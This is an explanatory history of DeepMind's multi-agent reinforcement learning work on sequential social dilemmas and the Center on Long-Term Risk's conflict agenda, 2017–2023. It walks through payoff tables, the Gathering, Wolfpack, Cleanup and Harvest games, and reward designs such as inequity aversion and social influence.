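# DeepMind's Cooperative AI Programme and the Center on Long-Term Risk's Conflict Agenda, 2017–2023

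## The games and terms both groups used

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems, and the people who use them, can work together when their interests partly agree and partly conflict. Researchers call such situations mixed-motive. Social scientists had long studied them in arms races, pollution and the overuse of common resources, often using a few simple two-player games. Between 2017 and 2023, DeepMind and the Center on Long-Term Risk, both based in London, applied those games to artificial agents for different reasons.

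DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, came to the subject from machine learning. In 2017 five of its researchers trained agents in simulated worlds where each agent could leave the other in peace or gain at its expense. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) hoped that such simulations would help people understand and control complex systems like the economy, traffic and the planet's ecology. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) worked on reducing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In March 2020 CLR (2020) announced that it had dropped its old name, the Foundational Research Institute, after moving to London and hiring Jesse Clifton as research director. It put its staff that year at about ten full-time equivalents. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) set out CLR's research agenda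 on conflict (the "conflict agenda"). It aimed to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation, such as destructive conflict and coercion, among transformative AI systems, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

### Payoff tables, Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimality

A payoff table lists what two players get from every combination of their choices. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, each without knowing the other's choice. The cell where the row and column meet shows the row player's payoff first and the column player's second, and higher numbers are better.

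The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Leibo and colleagues' version, the police hold two suspects in solitary confinement and have enough evidence to imprison each for one year. They offer both the same deal. A suspect who testifies against a silent partner goes free while the partner serves three years, but if both testify, both serve two. The following table counts each year in prison as −1. Clifton uses the same numbers.

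| | Column stays silent | Column testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **Row stays silent** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Row testifies** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If the column player stays silent, the row player gets 0 by testifying and −1 by staying silent. If the column player testifies, the row player gets −2 by testifying and −3 by staying silent. Testifying is better either way, and the column player faces the same payoffs, so both testify and serve two years each when they could have served one. This can happen even if the players aren't selfish. In the more general reading given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the payoffs can represent any goals, and players who each pursue their goals rationally may all achieve less than if they had not acted rationally.

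A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only its own. Write u₁(a, b) and u₂(a, b) for the payoffs of the row and column player when the row player plays a and the column player plays b. The pair (a\*, b\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

u₁(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₁(a, b\*) for every a, and u₂(a\*, b\*) ≥ u₂(a\*, b) for every b.

In the table above, only the cell where both suspects testify meets this condition. In every other cell, at least one suspect would do better by switching to testifying.

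An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Mutual testimony is not Pareto-optimal, because both suspects do better if both stay silent. The other three outcomes are Pareto-optimal, including the two in which one suspect goes free and the other serves three years, so a Pareto-optimal outcome is not necessarily fair.

### The social dilemma conditions

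The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to a family of games in which each player can cooperate or defect. Four letters stand for the payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, and P is the punishment for mutual defection. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
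| **Row cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Row defects** | T, S | P, P |

Macy and Flache (2002), two sociologists who simulated simple learners in these games, called a game a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation is better than an even chance of exploiting the other player or being the one who loses out.
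- T > R or P > S: a player has a reason to defect, either greed (T > R) or fear (P > S), or both.

The condition 2R > T + S matters most when the same players meet repeatedly, since they could then take turns exploiting each other and average (T + S)/2 a round. If R = 3, S = 0 and T = 7, the condition fails, and taking turns would earn each player 3.5 a round, against 3 for steady cooperation. It would then be odd to treat mutual "cooperation" as the outcome the players should aim for.

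Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, illustrate the conditions with three games. All three pass:

| Game | R | T | P | S | R > P | R > S | 2R > T + S | Greed: T > R | Fear: P > S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 > 1 | 3 > 0 | 6 > 4 | yes, 4 > 3 | yes, 1 > 0 |
| Chicken | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 > 0 | 3 > 1 | 6 > 5 | yes, 4 > 3 | no, 0 < 1 |
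| Stag Hunt | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 > 1 | 4 > 0 | 8 > 3 | no, 3 < 4 | yes, 1 > 0 |

The games use the same four payoffs and differ only in which outcome gets each one. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), who replicated Macy and Flache's simulations, write each game as an ordering of these payoffs in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*. The Prisoner's Dilemma is T > R > P > S. Swapping P and S gives Chicken, while swapping T and R instead gives Stag Hunt.

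These small swaps change the strategic problem a good deal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear are both reasons to defect, and a player scores one point more by defecting whatever the other player does. Clifton describes the standard application, an arms race in which two states would both be better off disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds up.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Swerving is cooperation and driving on is defection. A driver who expects the other to swerve should drive on, for 4 points instead of 3, and a driver who expects the other to drive on should swerve, for 1 point instead of 0. The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on, each favouring the driver who drives on. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers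 randomise. If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q on average and driving on earns 4q. These are equal at q = 1/2, so each driver drives on half the time. They crash in one game out of four, and each averages 2 points, compared with 3 if both always swerved.

In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch smaller game alone. Neither gains by abandoning a partner who cooperates, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. It is also the only Pareto-optimal outcome. Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, because a hunter who pursues the stag alone gets nothing. With the payoffs above, a hunter does better by cooperating only if the other is more than 50% likely to cooperate, so the obstacle to cooperation is distrust.

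Clifton states the same four conditions as the DeepMind researchers and, like them, credits Macy and Flache, so the two groups agreed on what a social dilemma is. Clifton uses different numbers for Chicken: 0 each when both swerve, 1 and −1 when only one does, and −10 each for a crash. That table fails the condition 2R > T + S, since both sides equal 0. This looks like a slip in the example, and lowering T slightly would fix it.

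A crash leaves each driver 3 points below mutual cooperation in DeepMind's table and 10 points below in Clifton's. With Clifton's numbers, each driver in the mixed equilibrium swerves nine times out of ten, so they crash in one game out of a hundred. A worse crash makes drivers swerve more often, but they still sometimes crash, and a rare but enormous loss is the sort of outcome that worried CLR.

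Researchers in both groups thought that tables like these left out too much, but they chose different alternatives. DeepMind's researchers replaced the single choice with behaviour over many steps, in games they named sequential social dilemmas. Clifton turned to political scientists' bargaining models of war, in which each side has private information about its own strength and what it would lose by fighting.

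### Bach or Stravinsky

Players can also fail to cooperate when neither has any temptation to exploit the other. Two friends want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but each would rather hear the wrong composer in company than the right one alone. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, a paper by researchers from both groups and from several universities, give the game these payoffs:

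| | Column goes to Bach | Column goes to Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row goes to Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row goes to Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both outcomes in which the friends meet are Nash equilibria, because if either friend switched concerts alone, both would get 0. Both outcomes are also Pareto-optimal. But the row player prefers to meet at the Bach concert and the column player at the Stravinsky concert, and if each goes to their favourite, both get 0.

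The social dilemma conditions do not fit this game. If "cooperate" means going to the other friend's favourite concert and "defect" means going to one's own, then two friends who both cooperate or both defect miss each other and get the game's lowest payoff, so R = P = 0. If only one defects, they meet, and the defector gets T = 3 while the cooperator gets S = 2. The conditions R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S therefore all fail.

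Stastny and colleagues call a game a bargaining problem if it has several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict. Chicken is both a bargaining problem and a social dilemma, since its two unequal equilibria have payoffs of (4, 1) and (1, 4). The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is not a bargaining problem because it has only one equilibrium, which is worse for both players than mutual cooperation.

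In the mixed equilibrium, each friend goes to their favourite concert three times in five. They miss each other on 13 evenings out of 25 and average 1.2 points each, less than the 2 points a friend would get by giving way and attending the less-liked concert together. They do far better if they toss a coin that both can see and choose Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. They then meet every time and average 2.5 points each. Stastny and colleagues consider the coin intuitively the most reasonable solution because it yields the highest total and treats both players alike. This solution is attractive because the game is symmetric. When the payoffs are asymmetric, reasonable players may disagree about which outcome is fair, and Stastny and colleagues study this case.

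### Agents that learn

In a Nash equilibrium, no player who understood the game would have a reason to change their choice alone. An agent that learns by reinforcement need not know the payoff table. It tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and learns to repeat the actions that earned high rewards.

Macy and Flache's learners can cooperate by following a simple rule. Each has a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, the payoff it treats as good enough. A learner becomes more likely to repeat an action when the payoff is above that level and less likely when it is below. It ignores what the other player did or earned. Izquierdo and colleagues applied this rule to the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs in DeepMind's table and an aspiration level of 2. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so players who have reached steady cooperation never leave it, even though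 mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. The learners may also hover around a state in which each cooperates about 37 per cent of the time. Izquierdo and colleagues found that even occasional mistakes in the players' choices can change the model's behaviour dramatically.

DeepMind's 2017 agents used a more elaborate method, Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each step it moves the estimate towards what it has just experienced:

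Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent there. The number α sets the size of the correction, and γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the estimates, which lets the agent handle far more situations than a table could list.

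Two such agents in one world are independent learners if each treats the other as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues made this assumption to keep learning tractable, and they describe it as a form of bounded rationality. The agents do not reason about one another's learning, and each faces a world that keeps changing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where the agents cannot remember earlier rounds, independent learning pushes both towards defection. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 3q + 1, so defecting earns more whatever the partner is currently doing. Neither agent takes into account that its own defections are teaching the other to defect.

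Leibo and colleagues could accept this because they wanted to know what social effects emerge when every agent follows a particular learning rule, not what each agent ought to do. Clifton relied more on the analysis of rational players, but cautioned that AI systems produced by evolutionary methods, or with humans in the loop, may follow a messy set of rules of thumb that is hard to capture in a utility function.

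## 2017: DeepMind's sequential social dilemmas

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates or defects in a single move. In February 2017 Leibo and colleagues argued that payoff tables of this kind, which had guided research on social dilemmas for decades, leave out five features of real dilemmas:

- Real dilemmas play out over time.
- "Cooperative" describes a policy, meaning a whole way of acting, and not a single action.
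- Cooperation comes in degrees.
- The parties do not act at exactly the same moment, so each can respond to what the other is starting to do.
- Each party sees only part of the world and only some of what the others are doing.

Agents in a sequential social dilemma must also learn how to carry out their choices. An agent that would gain by driving off a rival must first learn to find it and hit it, whereas a suspect in the prisoner's dilemma needs no practice to testify. Leibo and colleagues pointed out that agents often learn whether to cooperate while they are still learning how, and that cooperating may be much harder or much easier to learn than defecting.

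### Cooperation as a policy

Leibo and colleagues built their definition on Markov games, which proceed in steps. At each step, the world is in some state, each player observes part of it, and all players act at once. The state and the actions determine each player's reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy specifies what a player does for each thing it might observe. A payoff table is a Markov game with only one state.

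If the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂ from a given starting state, player i can expect the long-term payoff

Vᵢ(π₁, π₂) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are player i's rewards at each step, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over chance events. The DeepMind agents normally used γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

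The researchers then choose two sets of policies, one that counts as cooperating and one that counts as defecting. Since cooperation comes in degrees, they pick a measure of behaviour, such as how often a player attacks, and set two thresholds. Policies that score below the lower threshold are cooperative, policies that score above the upper one are defecting, and policies in between belong to neither set. Taking a policy c from the cooperating set and a policy d from the defecting set gives four payoffs:

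R = V₁(c, c), S = V₁(c, d), T = V₁(d, c), P = V₁(d, d).

The Markov game, together with the two sets, is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs satisfy the social dilemma conditions for some starting states. The definition assumes that player 2 would get the same payoffs in player 1's place, so it covers only symmetric situations. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) extends it to asymmetric ones by giving each agent its own payoffs.

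Under this definition, researchers cannot tell from a simulated world's rules alone whether it contains a dilemma. They have to train agents in it and measure the agents' rewards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the dilemma as "not assumed but measured". The result also depends on which behaviour the researchers count as defection, which the definition does not specify.

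### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues tested the idea in two games on a two-dimensional grid. Each agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units. The agent saw a window of coloured pixels reaching 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. It could step in four directions, turn left or right, stand still or, in the game Gathering, fire a beam. An episode lasted 1,000 steps. At first the agents acted entirely at random, and the share of random actions then fell steadily to one in ten.

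Leibo told the journalist Jeremy Kahn that the agents had no short-term memory and so could not infer each other's intentions (*Google DeepMind Researches Why Robots Kill or Cooperate*, New Equipment Digest, 2017). They could react to what was in view but could not repay a partner for something it had done earlier in the episode, which ruled out reciprocity, one of the best-known ways people sustain cooperation.

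In Gathering, two agents collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. The agents can also fire a beam at each other, and an agent hit twice is tagged and leaves the game for a while. Tagging brings neither agent a direct reward or penalty, so the only reason to tag is to have the apples to oneself.

The researchers varied how long an apple took to grow back, which set how abundant apples were, and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. They called the length of this absence the "cost of conflict", but the victim bears it, and a longer absence makes tagging more attractive to the attacker. They measured aggressiveness as the number of times an agent fired its beam divided by the time both agents were in play.

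After 40 million training steps, the agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce or tagging removed a rival for a long time, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or tagged agents soon came back. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further learning changed how often the agents fired, they almost always fired more.

### Estimating the payoff table

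These results show when agents attack, but not whether Gathering is a social dilemma. To find out, Leibo and colleagues estimated what they called an empirical payoff matrix, the table that would result if each player chose between two ready-made policies at the start and then stuck with the choice. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained agents under many combinations of apple regrowth time and time-out length.
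2. They took policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short time-outs as cooperators, and policies from worlds with scarce apples and long time-outs as defectors.
3. They drew a cooperator and a defector for each of the two players, and matched them against each other for an episode in the version of Gathering they wanted to classify.
4. They entered the rewards in the matching cells as estimates of R, S, T and P.
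5. They repeated the draws and matches until the averages settled, and then checked the social dilemma conditions.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two peaceful agents collect 300 apples each, and two aggressive ones collect 150 each. When an aggressive agent meets a peaceful one, the aggressive agent collects 400 and the peaceful one collects 50. Then R = 300, P = 150, T = 400 and S = 50. These payoffs meet all the conditions for mutual cooperation, including 2R > T + S, since 600 is more than 450. Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both positive, at 100 each, so this version of the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

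Some versions of Gathering were not social dilemmas, but most of the social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. An agent has a reason to tag a peaceful rival because it can then take all the apples. It also has a reason to tag an aggressive rival, because two aggressive agents usually take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

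The table covers only two kinds of policy out of a vast number. If mutual defection is the table's only equilibrium, a defector would not gain by switching to the sampled cooperative policy, but might gain by switching to some other policy, such as one that dodges the beam and otherwise leaves the rival alone. The method can show a dilemma between two ways of behaving, but it does not find the equilibria of the whole game.

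### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves and chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, gets a reward, which is larger if both wolves are that close. In the story behind the game, a lone wolf may lose the carcass to scavengers, while two can protect it.

Leibo and colleagues varied the capture radius and the size of the team reward relative to the lone reward. They measured defection as two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so it is 0 if the wolves always capture together and 1 if they always capture alone. Defection fell as the team reward or the radius grew. A larger radius would have lowered the measure somewhat even if the wolves had moved exactly as before, because it counts wolves that are further away. The effect of the team reward is therefore better evidence that the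 wolves learned to cooperate. They learned either to meet first and then hunt together, or to have one wolf find the prey and wait for the other.

The researchers estimated payoff tables for Wolfpack as they had for Gathering, using policies trained in worlds with a large radius and team bonus as cooperators and policies trained in worlds with a small radius and bonus as defectors. Depending on the settings, the tables included the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. The framework therefore covered distrust, which is the obstacle in Stag Hunt, and disagreement over who gives way, which is the obstacle in Chicken, as well as the temptation to exploit a partner. Leibo and colleagues noted that all three games appeared but did not study the kind of disagreement found in Chicken. They were more interested in the settings where both Gathering and Wolfpack gave a Prisoner's Dilemma.

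### Why larger networks had opposite effects

An analyst who looked only at the type of payoff table would treat Gathering and Wolfpack alike in those settings. Leibo and colleagues showed that the games behave differently by changing the agents instead of the worlds:

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| They discount future rewards less | rises | rises |
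| They learn from a larger store of past experience | falls | falls |
| They have larger neural networks | rises | falls |

Patience probably encourages attacks in Gathering because tagging benefits the attacker only later, when it can collect apples undisturbed. But when apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, even patient agents do not learn to tag. A larger store of experience helps agents in Gathering avoid the beam more than it helps them aim it, and it helps wolves coordinate.

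Leibo and colleagues explained the effect of network size by how difficult cooperating and defecting were in each game. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while almost ignoring its rival, but to tag the rival it must track a moving target and aim. Defection is therefore harder, and larger networks learn it better. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore the other wolf, but a cooperative one must adjust to its partner's position, so cooperation is harder and larger networks are better at it. Greater capacity did not in itself make the agents more or less cooperative.

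This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly, for example by making the beam easier to aim. Gathering and Wolfpack also differ in many ways at once. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) made a cleaner comparison, using eight versions of a Stag Hunt on a five-by-five grid. In every version, two agents earned 25 each for reaching the stag together and 2 for reaching a plant, and an agent that reached the stag alone lost 1. Only the starting places and the stag's movement changed.

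In five versions, the agents earned enough to show that they hunted together at least some of the time. In the other three, all with a stag that moved at random, they almost always gathered only plants and earned about 4 between them instead of 50. The rewards alone do not explain this failure, because a player making a single choice between hunting and foraging with these payoffs should hunt if the other is more than about 12 per cent likely to join in. Yasir and colleagues' result supports the 2017 paper's main claim that games with the same payoff table can lead learning agents to very different outcomes.

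### The commons model

In Gathering, the apples always grew back, no matter how many the agents picked. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied a world where the agents could exhaust the supply. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a groundwater basin, is hard to keep anyone from using, and whatever one user takes is unavailable to the rest. Each user gets the whole benefit of taking more but bears only part of the harm from depletion. Standard theory predicts that self-interested users will overuse the resource, but real communities often avoid this.

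The agents were again independent deep Q-networks that picked apples for a reward. The chance that an apple grew back at a given spot depended on how many apples were left within a radius of two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| more than 4 | 10% |

An apple regrows after ten steps on average in a spot surrounded by other apples, and after a hundred in a spot with only one or two nearby. If the agents pick every apple in an area, nothing grows there again until the episode ends and the world resets. The agents can also fire a "time-out beam" that removes any agent it hits for 25 steps, with no direct reward or penalty for either side.

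When Perolat and colleagues put one agent in a small world by itself, it learned to harvest sustainably. It had no competitors, so it would have borne the full loss from overharvesting.

#### Four group measures

With many agents, individual rewards are a poor guide to how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues introduced four group measures, each averaged over episodes. Here gᵢ is the total reward of agent i in an episode with N agents and T steps.

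- **Efficiency** = (g₁ + … + g_N) / T. This is the group's total reward per step. The paper's text describes it as an average over players, but the formula divides by the number of steps.
- **Equality** = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |gᵢ − gⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ gᵢ). The fraction is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 1/N if one agent earns everything, which is about 0.08 for twelve agents.
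- **Sustainability** = (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects its rewards. If the agents harvest evenly through 1,000 steps, the result is about 500. If they harvest evenly for 200 steps and leave nothing, it is about 100.
- **Peace** = (NT − total time-out steps of all agents) / T. This is the average number of agents in play. It equals N if nobody tags anyone.

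The peace metric depends only on shots that hit, whereas the aggressiveness metric in Gathering also counted misses. The sustainability metric measures only when the agents collect their rewards, so a group can score well on it and still harvest very little.

#### Three phases of learning

The group went through three phases in training, the first of which Perolat and colleagues called *naïvety*. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents wandered and picked the apples they came across. Apples remained plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. The agents could detect no benefit from tagging, so they soon stopped, and peace rose.

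The next phase was *tragedy*. The agents had become so good at harvesting that the apples had no time to recover, and at the height of this phase they stripped the map about 500 steps into the episode. Every agent was worse off despite being more skilled. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had at the start of training, when they were acting at random.

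From about episode 1,500 the group entered *maturity*. The agents learned that when apples were very scarce, they could get more by tagging a competitor. Gradually, they learned to tag when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered and slightly passed their original levels. Tagging kept some agents out of the game at any moment, so fewer were picking apples and the supply could recover. Agents trained without the ability to tag often exhausted the apples before the episode ended.

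Conflict thus helped to save the commons, though nobody designed it to. The result shows that a single measure of cooperation can mislead. Fighting spread as the harvest recovered, so a researcher who tracked only peace would have concluded that the group was getting worse, and one who tracked only efficiency would have missed the fighting.

#### Territory and inequality

Perolat and colleagues then allowed only one of twelve agents to tag. That agent took over a small territory, drove the others away and harvested sustainably inside it. It earned more than the other eleven, which used up the apples on most of the map. People have formed similar territories in real fisheries and in laboratory experiments.

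When all the agents could tag, the map's layout determined how unequal their rewards became. On maps where each region had walls and a single entrance, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up on one such map, where the regions were of equal quality, but they never did on a map with one especially productive region. Being the first to learn this gave no lasting advantage on maps where the regions had several entrances or no walls.

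A two-by-two table cannot describe a dilemma among many players, so the researchers used Schelling diagrams, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. These show the average payoff for each of two choices, depending on how many players make each choice. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers no matter how many others tagged, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the group as a whole earned the most when seven players did not tag.

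*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of simulated worlds for training and testing agents, still uses these diagrams to check that a world poses a social dilemma. Its conditions extend the 2017 definition to any number of players. Full cooperation must be better than both full defection and cooperating among defectors. Defecting must also bring a higher reward than cooperating when few players cooperate (fear) or when many do (greed).

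### What the models were for

Both papers describe what happens when agents follow a given learning rule, and neither proposes a better one. DeepMind's researchers did not turn to methods that make agents cooperate until later work. Perolat and colleagues addressed their conclusions to social scientists as well as machine-learning researchers. They told the social scientists that agents can discover exclusion and territory for themselves, whereas most game theorists write these strategies into their models by hand. Leibo and colleagues suggested that their method could simulate the effects of outside interventions, and thought it might be especially important for policy where cooperation is hard to learn. Leibo told *Wired* that planners, for example, could try out a new traffic light in a model first to get an idea of how people would adapt. Quartz's *Google’s AI got “highly aggressive”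 when competition got stressful* repeats the example.

In their blog post, Leibo and colleagues called their agents an approximation of *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and self-interested actor of economic theory. In the paper, they wrote that the model covers only the part of cooperation that arises by habit, without conscious deliberation. The paper's description fits better, since the agents had no memory of earlier steps and did not reason about each other. Perolat and colleagues acknowledged that people who share a resource bargain, build consensus, think about each other's thoughts and appeal to officials, and that their agents could do none of this. They took the agents' partial success without these abilities as a sign that trial and error may sometimes be enough.

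Neither paper made any claim about dangerous AI. Leibo and colleagues thanked Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on existential risk, for discussions, but they did not write about such risks. They hoped to help control systems such as traffic and the economy. Agents in their simulations could lose time and apples, but each episode started afresh.

The press made the connection instead. Kahn began his article by asking whether "our robot overlords" would kill us or cooperate with us, though he also reported that the research had no immediate real-world application. HuffPost ran the headline *Google's New AI Becomes 'Highly Aggressive' To Get What It Wants*, but the researchers had used "aggressive" to describe frequent firing of the beam. In *Artificial intelligence*, Loukides (2017) objected to this sort of coverage and argued that we learn "nothing at all" from the experiments,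 since machines learn what we teach them and the designers had given these agents a gun. He was right that Gathering does not show that AI is inherently aggressive. But every agent in Gathering had the same beam, and how often the agents fired it depended on the supply of apples, the length of the time-out and the size of the network.

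## 2017 to 2020: training agents to cooperate

From July 2017, researchers at Facebook, OpenAI and DeepMind built agents designed to cooperate, unlike those in Gathering and the 2017 commons model. Some researchers changed an agent's reward so that it also depended on what the other agents earned. Others left the agent self-interested but changed how it responded to a partner, so that the partner would gain by cooperating.

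*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, a 2018 DeepMind paper by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, gives several reasons not to reward every agent for the group's total, although doing so would be simpler. An agent that earns reward from its teammates' work may learn to do nothing. Agents trained this way also adapt too closely to one another to cope with unfamiliar agents, and in real situations they may not have access to everyone's rewards. Finally, the researchers wanted to know how cooperation arises among individuals, and using a shared reward assumes cooperation from the start.

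### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues started from a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal outcomes. If N players earn r₁, …, r_N, player i values the result at

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The sums run over all the other players. The α term penalizes an agent for earning less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term penalizes it for earning more, which they compare to guilt. They got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, making the weight on envy a hundred times the weight on guilt.

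Suppose one of five agents has 10 points and the other four have 4 each. An envious agent subtracts from its own points 5/4 of the total by which others are ahead of it, so one with 4 points values its position at 4 − (5/4) × 6 = −3.5. If it gives up 1 point to deduct 50 from the leader, the amounts used in DeepMind's games, the leader drops to −40. The envious agent now has 3 points and is 1 behind each of the remaining three, so it values its position at 3 − (5/4) × 3 = −0.75. This is higher than before, so the agent has a reason to punish even when punishing earns it no points.

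Guilt looks negligible by comparison. With β = 0.05, the leader values its 10 points at 10 − (0.05/4) × 24 = 9.7. But agents in a simulated world earn rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals that fade over time:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t).

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is another number that sets how fast the running total fades. The penalty applies at every step while the gap lasts. If γλ were 0.95, one apple's contributions to the running total would add up to 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 over time. A guilty agent that ate an apple while the others had nothing would lose 20 × 0.05 = 1 to the guilt penalty, which cancels the apple's reward.

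### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested these rewards in two five-player games. In both, an apple is worth 1 point, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and any agent can fine another, with the point losses given above.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows their growth, and beyond a certain level none grow. Each episode starts just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the water. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the field. Each agent does better by staying to eat while others clean, but if they all stay, they all get nothing.

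Harvest resembles the commons model but uses fines instead of the time-out beam. An apple's chance of regrowing at each step is 5 per cent if at least three others remain nearby, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none. Agents cooperate in Harvest by leaving apples unpicked and in Cleanup by doing work that earns no direct reward.

To check that both games were social dilemmas, the researchers forced some agents to cooperate or defect and compared the payoffs. In Harvest, for example, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. Ordinary selfish agents failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

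In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents learned to cooperate, with two of them regularly cleaning large amounts of waste and the group collecting many apples. A guilty agent dislikes having more than the others, and cleaning quickly narrows that gap because it makes more apples for them to eat. Envy did not help, because fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

Envy had a larger effect than guilt in Harvest, where one envious agent in five could fine the others when they took too many apples. The apples lasted longer, but the group lost a great deal to fines. Guilt helped only a little, because the effect of picking any one apple depends on the exact arrangement of the others, which keeps changing.

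Hughes and colleagues thought both feelings serve as an early warning. Learning agents are bad at connecting an action with a distant consequence. Overharvesting does its damage much later, but inequality appears at once. When the researchers delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefit disappeared, which supports this explanation.

The same rewards can make agents destructive. In a side experiment, one player started with twice as many apples as the other, who could press a button to remove all of the richer player's uneaten apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples. Selfish agents can also benefit from guilty agents' work without contributing, and Hughes and colleagues needed a group made up entirely of guilty agents to get cooperation in Cleanup.

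### Influence and social value orientation

Inequity-averse agents have to observe what every other agent earns. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) avoided this requirement by rewarding an agent for affecting what others do. At each step, the agent estimates how its alternative actions would have changed another agent's choice. Its bonus is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the other agent's action probabilities given what the agent did and those probabilities averaged over what the agent might have done.

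Agents given a bonus for influencing other agents collected more than Hughes and colleagues' agents, whose totals Jaques and colleagues put at 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. One trained influencer in Cleanup moved only when it was chasing an apple, so other agents could infer from its movements that there was food outside their view. But an agent can also influence others by getting in their way, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that whether the bonus leads to cooperation may depend on the game.

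In a third approach, the designer gives each agent a preferred division of rewards, its social value orientation. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea from social psychology and expressed the division as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The agent has a target angle that represents how reward should be split between it and the others. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° the split is equal, and at 90° the others get everything. The agent loses reward in proportion to the difference between its target angle and the angle it observes.

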